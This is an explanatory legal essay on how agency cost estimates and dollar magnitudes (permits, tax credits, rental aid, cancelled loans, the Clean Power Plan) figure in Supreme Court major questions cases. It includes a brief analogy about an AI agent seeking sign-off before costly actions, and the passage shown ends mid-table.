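# Economic cost and dollar magnitude as triggers of the major questions doctrine

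## What the major questions doctrine is and where money enters it

Under the major questions doctrine, United States courts will not read an unclear statute as giving a government agency power over a matter of vast economic and political significance. The agency must show clear authorization, meaning statutory text that plainly grants the particular power it claims. Money matters to the doctrine as a measure of economic significance. Since 2000, Supreme Court justices have cited the size of an industry, the cost of a rule or the value of a benefit as a reason to doubt that Congress left a decision to an agency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), three justices reasoned the same way about tariffs that the President had imposed.

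### General words and inferred authority

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, and Congress often grants them in general terms. Legislators cannot foresee every case a law will have to cover, and they usually know less about the details than the agency's engineers or doctors. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's "Major Questions" Doctrine* (2022) describes such broad grants as common.

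Some statutes expressly leave a decision to an agency. For example, Congress exempted certain home companions from federal wage law and told the Secretary of Labor to define who qualified. Other statutes use flexible terms, as when Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate power plants under one provision if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". Both kinds of wording give the agency some discretion.

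Disputes arise when an agency relies on inferred authority, using general words in a statute to do something the words do not mention. In one part of the Clean Air Act, Congress told EPA to set emission limits for existing plants by identifying the "best system of emission reduction" that had been adequately demonstrated. For decades EPA took "system" to mean equipment or practices at the plant, such as scrubbers. In 2015 it took the word to cover shifting electricity generation across the whole grid from coal to gas, wind and solar, and it projected that coal's share of generation would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. A company or state that objects to such a rule can sue, and a court then has to decide whether the statute's words authorize it.

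The major questions doctrine matters when an agency's reading of a statute is possible but a judge still doubts that Congress meant it. When the Supreme Court (2022) rejected EPA's reading in *West Virginia v. EPA*, it accepted that shifting generation could count as a "system" in the bare sense of the word. It also accepted that the agencies in its earlier cases had some basis in the text for their readings.

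### Deference under Chevron, and its end

For forty years, an agency in this position had an advantage in court under a two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The case concerned whether a whole group of polluting devices could count as one "stationary source". Under the Supreme Court's test, a judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, its answer governed. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept the agency's reading so long as it was permissible, even if the judge would have read the statute differently. This rule, known as Chevron deference, rested on a presumption that Congress wanted agencies to fill the gaps it left in the statutes they run.

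The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*. The Court reasoned that many ambiguities are accidents of drafting, so an ambiguity is poor evidence that Congress chose the agency to resolve it. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, as the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires. If they conclude that the best reading gives the agency discretion, they "must respect the delegation" (*Loper Bright*, quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024).

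The older major questions cases make sense only against this background. While *Chevron* stood, a large economic stake could be a reason not to defer to the agency's reading of a statute. Courts no longer give any agency that deference, so only the stronger version of the doctrine remains. It can lead a court to reject a reading that, by the Supreme Court's own account, would survive in an ordinary case.

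### From "major questions" to clear authorization

The name goes back to a 1986 article by Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice. Breyer suggested that the importance of a legal question was one factor in deciding whether judges should defer to an agency's answer. He reasoned that Congress was more likely to have answered "major questions" itself and to have left "interstitial matters", the small gaps between a statute's main provisions, for the agency to work out from day to day.

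Breyer illustrated the difference between major and minor questions with two disputes from the 1940s over who counted as an employee under federal labor law. Jonas (2023), in *Take the Politics Out of Political Significance*, discusses these examples, which later judges have ignored. One dispute concerned newsboys who distributed papers in Los Angeles, and Breyer thought it minor. The other concerned shop foremen across the country, and he thought it major because it "raised political, as well as policy, concerns". As Jonas observes, Breyer took no notice of the economic difference between the two. He may still have thought money relevant, since a ruling on the nation's foremen presumably had larger economic stakes than a ruling on newsboys in one city. He also judged importance within the field of labor relations, without reference to the national economy.

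*The Major Questions Doctrine*, a critical history in the California Law Review, explains that his sentence came from a list of practical considerations for everyday appeals, so he was not proposing a special rule for big cases either. Besides importance, the list included such things as the agency's expertise and whether it could be trusted to give a balanced answer.

The Supreme Court used Breyer's sentence fourteen years later in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), a case in which he dissented. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had disavowed any power over tobacco since its creation, but in 1996 it relied on its authority over "drugs" and "devices" to restrict the sale and marketing of tobacco to minors. The Court set the rules aside by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, argued that the statute was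 a poor fit for tobacco, because the FDA had to make sure that products were safe and no tobacco product is. She added that Congress had passed milder tobacco laws of its own, such as those on cigarette labels, after the FDA had assured Congress for decades that the agency had no such power.

O'Connor turned to the size of the matter only near the end of her opinion. She wrote that in "extraordinary cases" a judge should hesitate before concluding that Congress had silently handed over a decision, and that this was such a case because the FDA was claiming control of an industry that made up "a significant portion of the American economy". She gave no figure, and the phrase describes the size of the tobacco industry rather than what the rules would have cost it. *The Major Questions Doctrine* estimates that the first nine-tenths of her opinion went to ordinary arguments about the statute,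 so economic size was at most a supporting reason. Congress explicitly gave the FDA the missing authority to regulate tobacco products in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*.

In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Attorney General claimed the power to revoke doctors' licenses to prescribe controlled drugs if they prescribed them for assisted suicide, which Oregon allowed. The Court rejected the claim, partly because the country was engaged in an "earnest and profound debate" on the subject. Very little money was at stake. Jonas calculates that even valuing the life of each of the 38 Oregonians who died this way in 2005 at $10 million gives a total of only $380 million. *Gonzales* did not claim to apply a major questions doctrine, but the Court has since counted it among the doctrine's precedents. If it belongs there, a question can be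 major on political grounds alone.

The Supreme Court added the word "vast" in 2014, in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*. EPA had interpreted "air pollutant" to include greenhouse gases in the part of the Clean Air Act that requires permits for large sources of pollution. Taken literally, that reading would have required permits for millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that courts are skeptical when an agency discovers in an old statute a power to regulate "a significant portion of the American economy", and that they expect Congress "to speak clearly" before it assigns decisions of vast economic and political significance. Scalia applied to a kind of regulatory power the phrase about the American economy that O'Connor had used to describe one industry.

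Lawyers disagree about how much Scalia changed. Leiter (2014) accused the Court of inventing a new presumption in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*. Jonas thinks the word "vast" narrows the doctrine, because fewer matters are vast than significant. Both may be right, since the doctrine could apply to fewer cases but leave agencies worse off in them. *The Major Questions Doctrine* offers a milder reading, in which the lack of clear authorization was one of several points against EPA. Scalia spent pages on the unworkable results of EPA's interpretation, results that EPA itself conceded. He would hardly have needed those pages if the missing authorization had been enough to decide the case.

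The Court first tied the idea to a dollar amount in *King v. Burwell* (2015), when it cited "billions of dollars in spending each year" on health insurance tax credits. The sum was one reason the justices interpreted the statute themselves instead of deferring to the tax authorities. They still upheld the credits, so the amount affected whether the agency received deference but did not determine the outcome.

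By 2022, a large dollar amount could have a greater legal effect. *West Virginia v. EPA*, which concerned shifting electricity generation away from coal, was the first case in which the Court used the doctrine's name (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, said that in an extraordinary case an agency needs "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" and must point to "clear congressional authorization". He based this on the separation of powers, under which Congress makes the laws and the executive carries them out, and on a practical judgment that legislators rarely grant sweeping powers through vague terms or minor provisions.

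Justice Elena Kagan answered in dissent that the earlier cases had been ordinary statutory interpretation. Roberts replied that a requirement of clear authorization is plainly something distinct, and he cited *Utility Air* for it. His reply depends on his reading of that 2014 opinion, and the history gives Kagan a good deal of support. The dispute matters less to anyone applying the rule today, because the 2022 majority stated the requirement outright.

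### When a sum counts as evidence

Besides money, judges also consider whether the agency has used the power before, how much of the economy or daily life the power would reach, whether Congress and the public have fought over the issue, and whether the matter is part of the agency's usual work.

Money looks like the easiest of these signs to measure. Jonas argues that economic significance means the expected dollar impact of the agency's action, while political significance remains undefined. *The Major Questions Doctrine* is more pessimistic and finds that the Court has made no serious effort to define the doctrine's outer limits. To decide when a sum is large enough that general statutory language cannot authorize the agency's action, a judge has to settle what to count, whose estimate to believe, what to compare the figure with, and how much weight to give the result.

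The same question comes up for an AI agent, a system that takes actions, such as making purchases or changing files, for a person or body called its principal. Principals often give general instructions. For example, a manager might tell an AI agent to keep the company's website online without mentioning a two-year contract for extra servers that would serve this purpose. If the agent signs the contract, it is relying on inferred authority, much as EPA did with the word "system".

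Roberts's practical reason, unlike his constitutional one, also applies in a private company, because people who mean to hand over a very expensive decision usually say so. An AI agent might therefore use a monetary scale to decide when to stop and ask for sign-off, which is the principal's explicit approval of a particular action before the agent takes it. The court cases show how well money has worked as that kind of signal among people who had strong reasons to argue about it.

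## Deciding what money to count: permits, tax credits, rent and cancelled loans

Compliance costs are what people and firms must spend to obey a rule. If a rule requires factories to install filters, for example, the factories pay for equipment, engineers and paperwork. This spending uses up labor and materials that could have gone into something else. When an agency pays out a tax credit or cancels a debt, it makes a transfer, in which the recipient gains roughly what the payer loses.

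A judge measuring the stakes of a decision could count either compliance costs or transfers. Between 2014 and 2023, in cases about whether Congress had left a decision to an agency, the Supreme Court cited the cost of pollution permits, spending on tax credits, a fund of emergency rental aid and the value of cancelled student loans. The majority did not distinguish between the two kinds of money in any of these cases.

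### Permits for hotels and office buildings

The Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) concerned two Clean Air Act permit programs for stationary sources such as factories and power plants.

The construction program, which aims at the "prevention of significant deterioration" of air quality, requires a permit to build or alter a "major emitting facility". Congress defined such a facility as one that could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of plant. An applicant must analyze the pollution the project would cause, show that it will not violate any air-quality standard, and use the best available control technology for every regulated pollutant. The permitting authority, usually a state, must hold a public hearing and decide within a year.

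The operating permit program, Title V of the Act, has a threshold of 100 tons a year of any air pollutant. A Title V permit collects a plant's existing obligations in one document, which makes them easier to enforce, but it generally adds no new pollution limits. The paperwork is still heavy, since the owner must file a compliance plan and certify compliance every year. The owner must also accept inspections.

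These thresholds suit pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, which only large plants emit in hundreds of tons. Sources emit orders of magnitude more greenhouse gas, so a large hotel or apartment building can exceed 250 tons a year.

The mismatch became a legal problem after *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Court held that the Act's general definition of "air pollutant" includes greenhouse gases. EPA went on to regulate emissions from new cars, and it concluded that greenhouse gases now counted as "any air pollutant" in the permit programs too. The agency knew what this would mean at 100 and 250 tons. It wrote EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) to avoid that result, and it published estimates of what would happen otherwise. Justice Scalia quoted them in his opinion for the Court:

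| | Existing programs | With greenhouse gases at 100 and 250 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need an operating permit | fewer than 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

EPA also expected the sources that newly needed operating permits to pay a total of $147 billion in permitting costs, or about $24,000 each. Scalia gave no period for the $147 billion, while the administrative costs are yearly, so the two figures can't simply be added. They also overlap if the applicants' costs include fees that pay for the officials' work.

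The total administrative costs grew because the number of permits grew. A construction permit costs an average of about $15,000 to administer in the existing program and about $18,000 in the enlarged one, while the average for an operating permit falls from a little over $4,000 a year to about $3,400. The dollar totals here therefore measure roughly the same thing as the number of sources.

None of these sums was the cost of what EPA did. In the Tailoring Rule, it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year, up to 1,000 times the statutory figure. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Holds Industrial Sources Cannot Be Required to Obtain PSD* counts more than 300 applications for construction permits covering greenhouse gases in a little over three years under that rule, or roughly 100 a year. Some of those plants probably needed a permit for other pollutants anyway.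 The same article puts the number of construction permits before greenhouse gases were covered at 280 a year, while Scalia's figure is 800. The difference is small next to 82,000, but using 280 makes the increase nearly three hundredfold instead of about a hundredfold.

Scalia counted the larger sums because he held that EPA had no power to set the higher thresholds it hoped would make its reading of "any air pollutant" reasonable. Congress had written thresholds of 100 and 250 tons into the Act, and an agency's power to fill gaps in a statute does not let it replace a number with one it prefers. Without the Tailoring Rule, EPA's reading would apply at the statutory tonnages and the full cost would follow. EPA could not have prevented this by declining to enforce the law, because the Act lets private citizens sue polluters, who then face penalties of up to $37,500 a day. EPA's restraint was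 also provisional, since it had said that it might lower its threshold, though not below 50,000 tons, and that it would look at small sources again by 2016.

A judge who measures a claim of power in dollars therefore has to choose between the cost of the agency's action and the cost of everything its reading of the statute would permit. There is a good argument for the wider figure, since a court that accepts a reading for one rule will find it hard to reject the same reading for a later, larger rule. But the wider figure is easy to inflate, because almost any general power looks ruinously expensive if one imagines an agency using it fully. *Utility Air* largely avoids this problem because the statute set the tonnage thresholds and the agency itself had worked out the consequences.

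Even so, the size of the cost depended on a disputed reading of the statute. Justice Breyer, writing for four justices in partial dissent, agreed that a 250-ton threshold was far too low for greenhouse gases and that requiring permits at that level would be extremely expensive. He and Scalia both thought the statute had an unwritten exception to deal with this. Scalia read it into the words "any air pollutant", which excluded greenhouse gases from the definition, whereas Breyer read it into "any source", which excluded only the small emitters. Under Breyer's reading, EPA could regulate the largest emitters without anyone having to pay the $147 billion.

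The dollar figures mattered less to the legal reasoning than their size suggests. Scalia gave them while arguing that EPA's reading conflicted with the design of the Act, which Congress wrote for a fairly small number of large plants. He wrote that the excessive demands on government resources were reason enough to reject the reading. When he turned to the lack of clear authorization, he cited tens of thousands of construction projects and millions of operating permits, and did not repeat the dollar figures.

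A substantial part of the program survived. Many plants need a construction permit anyway because they emit conventional pollutants. Seven justices agreed that EPA could also require these "anyway" sources to use the best available control technology for greenhouse gases, if they emit more than a trivial amount. The government's lawyer told the Court that "anyway" sources produce about 83 percent of greenhouse gases from American stationary sources. The additional sources that EPA wanted to cover under the Tailoring Rule produce about 3 percent. *Supreme Court Backs Carbon Pollution Controls*, a commentary by the environmental group NRDC, reports that Scalia said from the bench that EPA was "getting almost everything it wanted".

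Scalia did not estimate the cost of the part he upheld. He reasoned that EPA would be "moderately increasing the demands" on plants it already regulated, not extending its jurisdiction to millions of entities it had never regulated. The added controls might well cost a large power plant more than a permit would cost a hotel. The majority was troubled by the number of people who would have to deal with the agency for the first time, and a dollar total reflects that number only when, as here, each of them pays about the same.

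### Tax credits worth "billions" a year

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, provides tax credits to help people with household incomes between 100 and 400 percent of the federal poverty line buy coverage. The government pays the credit in advance to the person's insurer. The formula for the credit refers to plans bought through "an Exchange established by the State". An exchange is a marketplace where people compare and buy insurance. Only 16 states and the District of Columbia had set one up. The federal government ran the exchanges in the other 34 states, as the Act provided. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued a rule that made the credits available on both state and federal exchanges.

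The four plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case *King v. Burwell* (2015) lived in Virginia, a state with a federal exchange, and challenged a rule that gave them a tax credit for buying insurance. The Affordable Care Act required most people to buy insurance or make a payment to the IRS, but it exempted anyone for whom insurance would cost more than 8 percent of income. The credit was a transfer to the plaintiffs, but it also imposed a compliance cost on them, because it lowered their price below that threshold and they then had to buy insurance they did not want or pay the IRS.

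The "billions" that Chief Justice Roberts cited covered only the transfer, and his opinion for six justices gives no exact figure or source. He also did not separate the credits in the 34 states, the only ones the lawsuit threatened, from those elsewhere. About five or six million people could have been affected, according to Justia's summary of the case. Scalia, who dissented, spoke of tens of billions of dollars, according to the New York Times. Any of these figures was enough for Roberts to show that the question was important, though a judge applying a dollar threshold would have wanted a better one.

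A federal appeals court had found the words about exchanges ambiguous and deferred to the IRS. Roberts refused to defer, both because the question was important and because he thought Congress especially unlikely to have left it to the IRS, which has no expertise in health insurance policy.

Roberts may also have wanted a lasting interpretation. Moncrieff (2015), in *King, Chevron, and the Age of Textualism*, notes that his only substantive question at oral argument was whether deference to the IRS would allow a later administration to change the interpretation. Moncrieff regards that question as crucial to Roberts's thinking. Under *Chevron* the answer was generally yes, since an agency could move from one permissible reading to another. A new administration could therefore have withdrawn the credits after insurers and millions of customers had come to rely on them. Once the Court had interpreted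 the statute itself, only Congress or a later Court could change the result.

The government still won. Roberts conceded that the plaintiffs' plain-meaning arguments were strong, but he found the wording ambiguous when read alongside the rest of the Act. For instance, Congress told the federal government to establish "such Exchange" where a state set up none, which suggested that Congress meant state and federal exchanges to be equivalent.

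The Act barred insurers from turning people away or charging them more because of poor health. Several states had tried such rules in the 1990s without credits or a requirement to buy insurance. Healthy people waited until they were ill to buy coverage, premiums rose, more people dropped out and insurers left the market. Roberts feared that the plaintiffs' reading would cause the same "death spiral" in the 34 states with federal exchanges. About 87 percent of buyers on those exchanges used a credit in 2014, and without it nearly all of them would have become exempt from the coverage requirement. One study he cited predicted that premiums would rise by 47 percent and enrollment would fall by 70 percent. Another predicted 35 and 69 percent.

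Economic magnitude thus helped both sides in *King*. The Court treated the cost of the credits as a reason to decide the question itself instead of deferring to the IRS, but it treated the damage from withholding them as a reason to reach the same answer as the IRS. If Roberts had demanded clear authorization, as he did in *West Virginia* seven years later, a concession that the words were ambiguous could have lost the government the case. But the executive also claimed different things in the two cases. If the government's reading in *King* was right, Congress itself had granted the credits, and the IRS had no discretion to withhold them.

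### Rental aid as a stand-in for landlords' losses

In March 2020, Congress imposed a 120-day ban on evictions from properties with certain federal support. After it expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a broader ban. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, for a month, and the CDC extended it several more times. It lapsed at the end of July 2021, and three days later the CDC imposed a nearly identical ban for counties with high transmission of COVID-19.

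The CDC relied on a provision of a 1944 law. The provision's first sentence lets the Surgeon General make regulations that "in his judgment are necessary" to stop communicable diseases from spreading between states. The second sentence lists measures such as inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures". Associations of realtors and property managers in Alabama and Georgia sued and won at the Supreme Court in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021).

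The two sides disagreed about how much the CDC's eviction ban cost landlords. In their unsigned opinion, the justices did not try to resolve the dispute. They called the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in emergency rental assistance "a reasonable proxy" for the ban's economic impact. Congress appropriated $25 billion in December 2020 and more than $21.5 billion the following year, according to *Supreme Court allows CDC's eviction moratorium to stand*, an article about an earlier stage of the case by the American Medical Association, which supported the ban.

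This figure has some appeal because neither party had prepared it for the lawsuit, and the legislators who chose it had to consider how much rent was going unpaid across the country. But the opinion does not explain the link any further, and there are three problems with it.

Tenants still owed rent under the eviction ban, and to qualify for protection they had to declare that they were paying as much as they could. Landlords lost any rent that tenants never paid back, along with the chance to let the home to someone else. The aid existed to pay that rent, so a larger fund could lower the ban's cost to landlords if the money reached them.

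Congress also created the fund in response to the pandemic more than to the ban. Tenants who lost their jobs would have fallen behind on rent whether or not their landlords could evict them, and Congress might have voted the same amount if the CDC had done nothing. The fund and the order also cover different periods. Congress approved the first half of the money in December 2020, while the order before the Court began in August 2021 and was due to expire two months later, on October 3.

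The rental aid was a transfer from taxpayers to tenants and their landlords. The Court used its size to measure a harm that was also mostly a transfer, from landlords to tenants who didn't pay their full rent. The aid was meant to offset that harm. Compliance costs, such as the legal work of checking which tenants qualified, would have been much smaller.

The $50 billion was a secondary consideration. The justices first read the two sentences of the 1944 law together and concluded that it covers measures aimed directly at disease, whereas keeping tenants in their homes affects the spread of infection between states only indirectly. They then added that even if the text were ambiguous, the scope of the claimed power would count against the CDC. As evidence of that scope, they cited the $50 billion along with the ban's reach, which covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between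 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. They also noted that the relationship between landlord and tenant is traditionally a matter for the states.

The justices also asked what else the CDC could do if its reading was right, such as ordering free grocery deliveries to the sick or making manufacturers give away computers so that people could work from home. Scalia had used dollars to measure the breadth of EPA's reading. In the eviction case, the dollar figures were for the ban itself, and the justices used hypothetical orders that nobody had costed to show how broad the CDC's reading was.

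Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, read the law's second sentence as adding to the CDC's powers instead of limiting them. He observed that nobody disputed the agency's authority to impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. This is a fair challenge to measuring power in money, because a strict quarantine of a few thousand people could cost very little and still be a more serious use of authority than delaying the collection of rent.

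A year later, when the Supreme Court reviewed its precedents in *West Virginia v. EPA*, it gave no dollar figure for either the eviction case or *Utility Air*. It described the eviction case in terms of the scope and novelty of the CDC's claim and Congress's failure to extend the ban, and *Utility Air* in terms of the millions of small sources that would have needed permits.

### Cancelled student loans

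Money was again prominent in the Supreme Court's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). The HEROES Act of 2003 allows the Secretary of Education to "waive or modify" the legal provisions that govern federal student aid when this is necessary to ensure that a war or national emergency does not leave people worse off financially in relation to their aid. In 2022 the Secretary cited the pandemic and used this power to cancel up to $10,000 of federal student debt for each borrower who had earned less than $125,000 in 2020 or 2021. Borrowers who had received Pell Grants, which go to students in financial need, could have up to $20,000 cancelled. Six states challenged the plan in court.

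Roberts cited two estimates of the program's size in his opinion for the Court. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for Congress, estimated that the program would cancel about $430 billion of principal, the amount borrowed and not yet repaid. The Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania used a budget model to estimate the cost to taxpayers at $469 billion to $519 billion, depending on how many borrowers the program eventually covered.

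The $430 billion is the reduction in what borrowers owe, whereas the cost to taxpayers is the money the government would otherwise have collected. That cost can be more than the principal if borrowers would have repaid in full with interest, or less if many of them would never have repaid, because cancelling a worthless debt costs the lender nothing. The figures also come from separate models with their own assumptions, so subtracting $430 billion from $469 billion does not give the lost interest.

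Both figures measure a transfer. Borrowers would have kept money they owed the government, and taxpayers would have had to make up for it through higher taxes, lower spending or more public debt. The program did not require anyone to buy equipment or apply for a permit.

Missouri was able to challenge the loan cancellation in court because of a much smaller sum. A plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury of its own, and a taxpayer's general interest in lawful spending is usually not enough. Missouri had created MOHELA, a nonprofit corporation that takes part in the student loan market. The cancellation would have cost MOHELA an estimated $44 million a year in fees, and the Court treated this as an injury to the state. Taxpayers would have borne hundreds of billions of dollars in costs but could not have sued on that ground alone. The hotels and offices in *Utility Air*, by contrast,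 would have paid the cost of a permit directly.

Roberts began with the statute, as the justices had in the eviction case. He wrote that to "modify" a provision is to change it moderately or in a minor way. Congress had already listed the situations in which the government could forgive loans, such as a borrower's death, total disability or bankruptcy, and the Secretary had extended forgiveness to nearly every borrower in the country. The power to "waive" did not authorize the program either, because earlier secretaries had used it only to lift particular legal requirements. The new program replaced existing provisions with a different scheme.

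The amount of money has some bearing even on this ordinary argument about words, because "modify" is a matter of degree. Cancelling $430 billion in loans is hard to describe as a moderate change to a list of narrow exceptions. A word like "system" in the Clean Air Act has no such limit, so a judge needs a reason outside the word to treat cost as relevant.

Roberts then turned to the major questions doctrine. The Secretary had argued that Congress meant to give him wide discretion in unforeseen emergencies. Roberts replied that the issue was who had the authority to act, and that the history of the HEROES Act and the program's economic and political significance gave the Court reason to hesitate. He cited the Wharton range as evidence of the economic significance. The Court held the program unlawful because the Secretary could not point to clear authorization for cancelling debt on this scale.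 Three justices dissented.

### Why the kind of money matters

The table sets out what the Court counted in each case and what the figure contributed.

| Case | Who would pay | Kind of money | Source of the figure | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Utility Air* (2014) | Owners of newly covered sources ($147 billion); permitting authorities ($1.5 billion and $21 billion a year) | Compliance costs and government administration | EPA's own estimates for the statutory tonnages | Helped show that EPA's reading did not fit the Act; EPA lost on new sources but kept its controls on "anyway" sources |
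| *King* (2015) | Taxpayers ("billions" a year) | Transfer to insurance customers | None given | The Court interpreted the statute without deferring to the IRS; the government won |
| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | Landlords; taxpayers funded the nearly $50 billion of aid | One transfer used to measure another | Money Congress had appropriated for rental aid | One of several reasons to expect clear language from Congress; the ban ended |
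| *Nebraska* (2023) | Taxpayers ($430 billion of principal; $469 billion to $519 billion in cost) | Transfer to borrowers | Congressional Budget Office; Wharton School | A reason to require clear authorization, after the Court had rejected the Secretary's reading of the text; the program ended |

An economist measuring the loan program's cost to the whole country would exclude most of the $430 billion, because borrowers would gain what taxpayers lost. The remaining cost would come from running the program and from changes in behavior, such as students borrowing more in the hope of another cancellation. The same economist would include most of the $147 billion in *Utility Air*, because the hours people spend on permit applications are used up, not transferred to someone else.

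Judges still have reason to consider transfers. They are trying to work out whether Congress delegated a decision to an agency, and legislators care a great deal about who pays and who receives. The Constitution also forbids the government to draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. A very large transfer of public money is therefore reasonable evidence that Congress would have wanted to decide the matter itself. A large compliance cost suggests instead that an agency is intruding far into private life or business. Congress might also want to decide that for itself, but for reasons that have little to do with control of public spending.

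Judges run into trouble when they apply the same dollar limit to transfers and compliance costs. Suppose one agency runs a benefit program worth $500 billion a year and adjusts a formula so that 2 percent of the money, or $10 billion, goes to different recipients. Another agency orders manufacturers to spend $10 billion on new machinery. The sums are equal, but the adjustment may be routine maintenance of a program that Congress made large on purpose, while the machinery order may be the first of its kind. A single dollar limit would repeatedly catch benefit agencies doing their normal work. If a judge raised the limit to avoid this, some very burdensome rules would fall below it.

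For transfers, it helps to ask how much of the amount the agency chose. In *King*, Congress had written the formula for the credits, and the IRS decided only whether customers of federal exchanges qualified. In *Nebraska*, the Secretary chose the cancellation amounts of $10,000 and $20,000 and the income limit. Both cases involved billions of dollars of public money, but the sum in *Nebraska* is much better evidence of the power the executive was claiming.

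Comparisons between cases involve the same confusion. Roberts compared the Wharton range, a forecast of what taxpayers would lose, with the rental aid in the eviction case, a fund used as a proxy for what landlords had lost. Both amounts were at least transfers. Neither should be listed with the $147 billion from *Utility Air* unless the list also shows who pays and whether anyone receives the money.

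Lawyers on either side can exploit this ambiguity. A challenger can cite the full amount of a transfer as though the country had lost it, an agency can reply that the net cost is close to zero, and both figures may be accurate. Some payments fit both definitions. The tariffs in *Learning Resources* were both a cost importers had to pay to comply with the law and a source of revenue for the Treasury.

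The two kinds of money also differ in whether anyone can get them back. The government can sometimes reinstate a cancelled debt or reclaim a credit it should not have paid, although people may have spent the money by then, but nobody can recover the time that went into a permit application. In the eviction case, the Court noted that landlords were losing rent "with no guarantee of eventual recovery", but it did so when weighing the harm of leaving the ban in force during the appeal, not when measuring the ban's economic significance.

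## Checking the estimate: whose figure, over what period, and net of what

A judge who has decided what kind of money to count still needs an estimate, and estimates for the same action can differ enormously. EPA expected its Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule on carbon dioxide from existing power plants, to cost $5 billion to $8 billion a year. Chief Justice Roberts told his colleagues in 2016 that the cost could reach $480 billion. Another federal body projected $1 trillion in lost economic output. The plan never took effect, but power companies still met its 2030 emissions target by 2019.

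### What the plan required and what the Court held

EPA wanted power plants to emit about 32 percent less carbon dioxide in 2030 than in 2005. It set emission limits and left the states to write the rules for individual plants. Chief Justice Roberts, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, described the three "building blocks" behind the limits. One was burning coal more efficiently, which would cut emissions only slightly because coal plants already ran near peak efficiency. The other two shifted generation to cleaner sources and accounted for most of the reductions.

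A plant's owner could comply by generating less electricity, building or investing in cleaner plants, or buying credits from companies that had cut their own emissions. No existing coal plant could meet the limits without doing one of these things. The limits were even stricter than those EPA set at the same time for new plants.

The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful. Under a new administration, EPA repealed it in 2019 and replaced it with a rule that relied only on efficiency improvements. A federal appeals court threw out both the repeal and the replacement in January 2021. The administration changed again soon after, and EPA said it would write a new rule instead of reviving the plan. The justices took the case anyway, because the agency still defended generation shifting and might have used it again.

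The Court held, six to three, that EPA could not base its limits on generation shifting. Roberts noted that the agency had used this part of the Clean Air Act only a handful of times since 1970, and always to make plants run more cleanly. Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar program. In his view, these facts made it a major questions case, and the word "system" was too vague to count as clear authorization. According to the official summary in Justia's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Court did not decide whether EPA may consider only measures taken at the plant itself.

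### Where the three forecasts came from

Roberts gave his cost figures in the factual background of the opinion. He wrote that, according to EPA's own modeling, the plan would close dozens of coal plants, eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, and impose "billions of dollars in compliance costs", which customers would pay through higher energy prices.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the numbers behind "billions" in a private 2016 memo, which became public in The New York Times' *Read the Supreme Court's Shadow Papers* (2026). EPA expected the plan to cost $1 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and $5.1 billion to $8.4 billion in 2030, depending on how the states chose to comply. The familiar "$5 billion to $8 billion a year" is therefore the cost for 2030, when the plan would have been fully in effect, not an average over several years.

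The $480 billion comes from a memo by Roberts in the same collection. He wrote that others had described the plan as the most expensive regulation ever imposed on the power sector, with net costs estimated at up to $480 billion in present value from 2017 to 2031. In a footnote he cited October 2014 studies by two consultancies, NERA Economic Consulting and Energy Ventures Analysis. Particle's *Leaked 2016 Supreme Court Memos*, a news summary, reports that NERA prepared its study for coal and fuel industry groups. Roberts conceded in the footnote that, given the sources, he thought the figures were "likely at the high end".

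Both studies also examined the plan as EPA first proposed it. Roberts thought the final version was similar in magnitude. However, Goffman (2026), in *The Clean Power Plan "Shadow Papers"*, recalls that utilities and states warned EPA that the proposal began with an abrupt, expensive "cliff", and that the agency responded by making the early reductions more gradual. Goffman worked on the plan at EPA and has an interest in defending it. But if he is right, a study of the proposal would tend to overstate what the final rule cost in its first years.

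The trillion-dollar figure comes from the Energy Information Administration, the statistics agency of the Department of Energy. Roberts cited its projection that the plan would keep retail electricity prices 10 percent higher in many states and reduce gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, by at least a trillion dollars by 2040, measured in 2009 prices to remove inflation. The agency's study dates from May 2015, five months before EPA published the final rule, so it too must concern the proposal.

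The opinion does not make clear whether the $1 trillion is a running total, but it almost certainly is, because a loss that large in one year would be several percent of the whole economy. Spread evenly over 25 years, it comes to $40 billion a year, or about a quarter of one percent of the roughly $16 trillion the economy then produced annually.

Lost output is also different from compliance cost. When a utility pays a builder for a wind farm, the utility bears a cost, but the wind farm counts toward GDP. Higher electricity prices can also reduce output in industries that never had to comply with the rule. Converting either figure into the other requires a model of the whole economy.

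| Sum | Who produced it | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $3 billion; $5.1 billion to $8.4 billion | EPA, for the final rule | Compliance cost in a single year | 2025; 2030 |
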